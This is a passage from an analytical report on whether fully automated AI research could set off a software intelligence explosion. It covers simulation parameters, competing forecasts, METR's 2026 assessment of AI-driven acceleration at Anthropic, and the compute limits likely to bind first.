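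The assumption that r falls steadily matters a lot. If r stayed at 1.2, the same doubling times would add up to 11 months, after which the level of software would become infinite. In the median case, diminishing returns end the explosion mainly because they worsen along the way.

To show which parameters matter most, the next table gives the years of AI progress that a company would gain in the first year when one parameter changes and the other three stay at their medians.

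| Parameter changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial jump | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| r | 1.0 | 11 (the ceiling) |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative of the four, but it affects the first year much less than the initial jump or r does. Both of those depend on how well extra labour can make up for scarce experiment compute. If labour is a poor substitute, the jump is smaller and r is lower, so a mistake about experiment compute makes both estimates wrong in the same direction.

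### Results and variants

Across all the random cases, the company has about a 60% chance of gaining at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of gaining at least ten years' worth. The chances of making these gains within four months are about 40% and 10%, respectively.

Making ten years' worth of progress in one year requires both a high r and a distant ceiling. In 40% of cases, the ceiling is less than ten years' worth of progress away, so that result is impossible whatever the other values are. With a median ceiling and a median jump, r has to start at about 2.2 or higher. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years' worth of progress in one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of software gains or a fundamentally new approach to AI.

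Adding retraining changes the chances by no more than two percentage points, as the section on training time explained. They change more in a second variant, where AI's help with research grows gradually over five years, while compute grows 4,096-fold, before the simulation reaches full automation. The chance of three years' progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%.

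Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to this variant's more generous values. They no longer lower r in advance for progress made before full automation, so the median r is 1.7, and they put the ceiling 9 to 19 years away. With these medians, r falls below 1 after 5.8 years' worth of progress instead of 1.8. Compute also grows in the variant's early years, so the variant doesn't isolate what software can do on fixed hardware.

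### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation does not separate training, experiment and inference compute, and it assumes that the chips can always run the extra AI researchers. A company in the simulation cannot move chips between uses or gain a temporary advantage from one very large training run.

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so a shortage of experiments cannot cap the pace in their simulation. Training runs in the simulation also never become too small for the next important method. AI may have to use far more compute to produce good training data than companies did in the past.

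In the simulation, people never slow the process down either. The company does not pause to check that its new AI systems are safe, to understand what they have discovered or to take legal advice. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out new chips, which would arrive in large numbers during an explosion that lasted a year or two.

### The sceptical forecast

According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of progress. Erdil and Barnett's Epoch AI essay on broad automation uses an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, and that number accounts for most of the disagreement.

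Suppose full automation multiplies research labour by 900, and labour and experiment compute start with equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.7, the pace of progress rises only about fivefold, or 2.6-fold if crowding applies. Labour's weight in research falls to about 0.06 and r to about 0.15, so progress slows from the first day. The company would gain six to nine doublings of software in the first year, which is roughly one year's worth of AI progress, or one order of magnitude of effective compute, compared with 4.4 in the median case.

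An elasticity of 0.91 would also prevent acceleration, but if the initial jump were still eightfold, the first year would bring about 2.1 years' worth of progress. Progress can therefore be fast without accelerating, and a small error in the elasticity matters much more for whether it accelerates than for whether it is fast.

The survey of research staff at OpenAI gives some indirect evidence on labour's weight. To keep coding agents, the median respondent was willing to give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If both losses would do the same harm, labour has a weight of about 0.41 and compute about 0.59. A labour weight of 0.41 lowers the median r from 1.2 to 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. Staff may judge the loss of colleagues differently from the loss of compute, but their answers fit Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute has a weight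 of at least 0.59.

### The faster forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects much faster progress. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median one in Kokotajlo and Lifland's research for that scenario.

The estimates differ mainly in the size of the initial speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI matching the best human programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, while AI better than the best human researchers would make it 417 times as fast. The top of Davidson and Houlden's range is 32 times, partly because they assume AI researchers only as capable as the people they replace. The dispute is therefore largely about how much more a researcher with better judgement can learn from the same number of experiments.

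A 417-fold jump would make training time the most urgent limit. With the other parameters at their medians in the simulation, three years' worth of progress would take about four days. No company could train a large new model that quickly, so most of the gain would have to come from changes to existing models or wait for the next training run.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project also brought forward its forecast of when AI will take over research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Previously, even the one who expected the fastest progress gave only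 a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They made the change mainly because of METR's investigation at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given such a large effect by November less than a 4% chance. The new dates come from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
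|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

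Most of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. When Lifland and colleagues also require their model to match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, it predicts a later date than February. They had no firm explanation for why their earlier model was wrong.

The forecast dates do not contradict Davidson and Houlden, who make no claim about when full automation will happen. The forecasts are also based on companies continuing to add chips. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that will show when the loop starts but not whether r is above 1 on fixed hardware.

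### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, changed these forecasts. The assessment is the most detailed outside study of how AI affects progress at a leading company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It then compared how fast the capability scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The data included three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports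 that Anthropic's own estimate, which excluded the newest models, was a 1.7-fold acceleration, compared with METR's 1.9.

The confidence interval around that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less specialised for the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

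METR also collected staff opinions in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, 12 times the labour makes software progress 2.1 times as fast if the increase works like extra people and 3.5 times as fast if it works like faster thinking. If growth in training compute supplied half of the old pace and continues unchanged, overall progress becomes 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast, close to what METR found. The agreement may be a coincidence. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

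The most useful evidence for telling these limits apart is missing. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, along with METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

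### How much of the acceleration came from more compute

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the company had a strong reason to increase its other research compute. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, the company will want twice as much compute to test them.

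He uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic increased labour and compute in step, AI labour accounts for only 55% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. METR attributes 80% of the total acceleration to AI, so AI labour accounts for 44% of the total and extra compute for another 36%.

Anthropic may have increased compute less than he assumes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) explains that labour's share would return to 80% if each doubling of research compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. But one researcher METR interviewed said they were short only of ideas and compute, no longer of code, which suggests compute was in demand. Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

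Tadepalli's split allows a rough estimate of progress on fixed hardware. Suppose, as before, that training compute supplied half of the old pace of overall progress and that software progress has become 2.8 times as fast. If AI labour accounts for 44% of that change on a logarithmic scale, software progress would have become about 1.6 times as fast without the extra research compute. Without growth in training compute either, overall progress would have been about 80% of its old pace. Even that may be too high, because the old pace of software progress also depended on growing experiment compute.

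A company can double its pace of progress with AI's help and still be far from a software intelligence explosion. Such an explosion may still be possible, because people did much of Anthropic's research in 2026, and full automation would add far more labour.

The split also affects company policy. Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling of the fastest earlier sustained pace of AI progress as a warning threshold if AI, and not just more compute, is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the removed evidence.

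### Longer tasks every few months

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. That pace is about a fifth faster than the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

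The trend is harder to interpret for research. METR added tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations but METR's staff found none of them useful. Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of real research tasks only when the tasks take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on capability scores predict lengths over 30 times greater.

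Time horizons also combine the effects of software and hardware. METR tests models from companies whose training runs and research compute have been growing for years. If software still accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, as Tadepalli assumed in his model of AI research, software alone would double them about every eight months. But that share includes discoveries that researchers made with growing experiment compute, so time horizons would probably grow more slowly on fixed hardware.

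### When each limit would take effect

The table lists the limits in roughly the order a company would meet them after full automation. The order could change, particularly among the first three.

| Limit | When it would take effect | What would relax it | Sign that it has taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Immediately, if labour is a poor substitute | Smaller tests that predict large runs well | Extra AI researchers add little unless experiment compute grows too |
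| Training time | Immediately, if runs still take months | Shorter runs, or updates to existing models | Better methods wait months for a model that uses them |
| Inference compute | Early, if each AI researcher needs a lot of compute | More efficient models, or a larger share of the chips | Companies ration agents even for work they do well |
| Diminishing returns | After about five months in the median simulation | More capable AI researchers, or new chips | Software doublings take longer although labour and experiments grow |
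| Size of training runs | After one or two very large runs | Pooled or new chips | Final training runs already use most research chips |
| Scale-dependent algorithms | When methods that suit current runs are nearly used up | Larger runs, or methods designed for the available scale | New methods help much more in larger runs |
| Hardware supply | When companies need growth that existing chips cannot provide | More factories, data centres and better chip designs | Chip prices rise while deliveries lag behind orders |
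| Effective limit of software | Probably last, after many orders of magnitude | Different hardware | Varied approaches stop improving at every scale |

Experiment compute is the limit most likely to bind first. It is already scarce, and full automation would add hundreds of times more labour without adding any chips for experiments. If researchers can learn enough from small tests, training time is the next most likely limit, because software doubles about nine times in the first three months of the median simulation.

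Unlike the other limits, diminishing returns affect progress from the start, but they may not stop acceleration until later. They also interact with the other limits. A shortage of experiments lowers r, which can end acceleration before ideas have become much harder to find. Longer software doubling times could therefore result from either limit. If a company gave its researchers more experiment compute and progress sped up by more than it had in similar tests before automation, the shortage of experiments would be the better explanation.

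Outsiders would need to know how companies divide their chips to recognise most of these signs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing compute allocation alongside the share of research that AI does. To show what limits progress when hardware is fixed, the figures would have to list experiments, running AI researchers and final training runs separately, because a company could move most of its chips from one use to another without changing its total for research and development.
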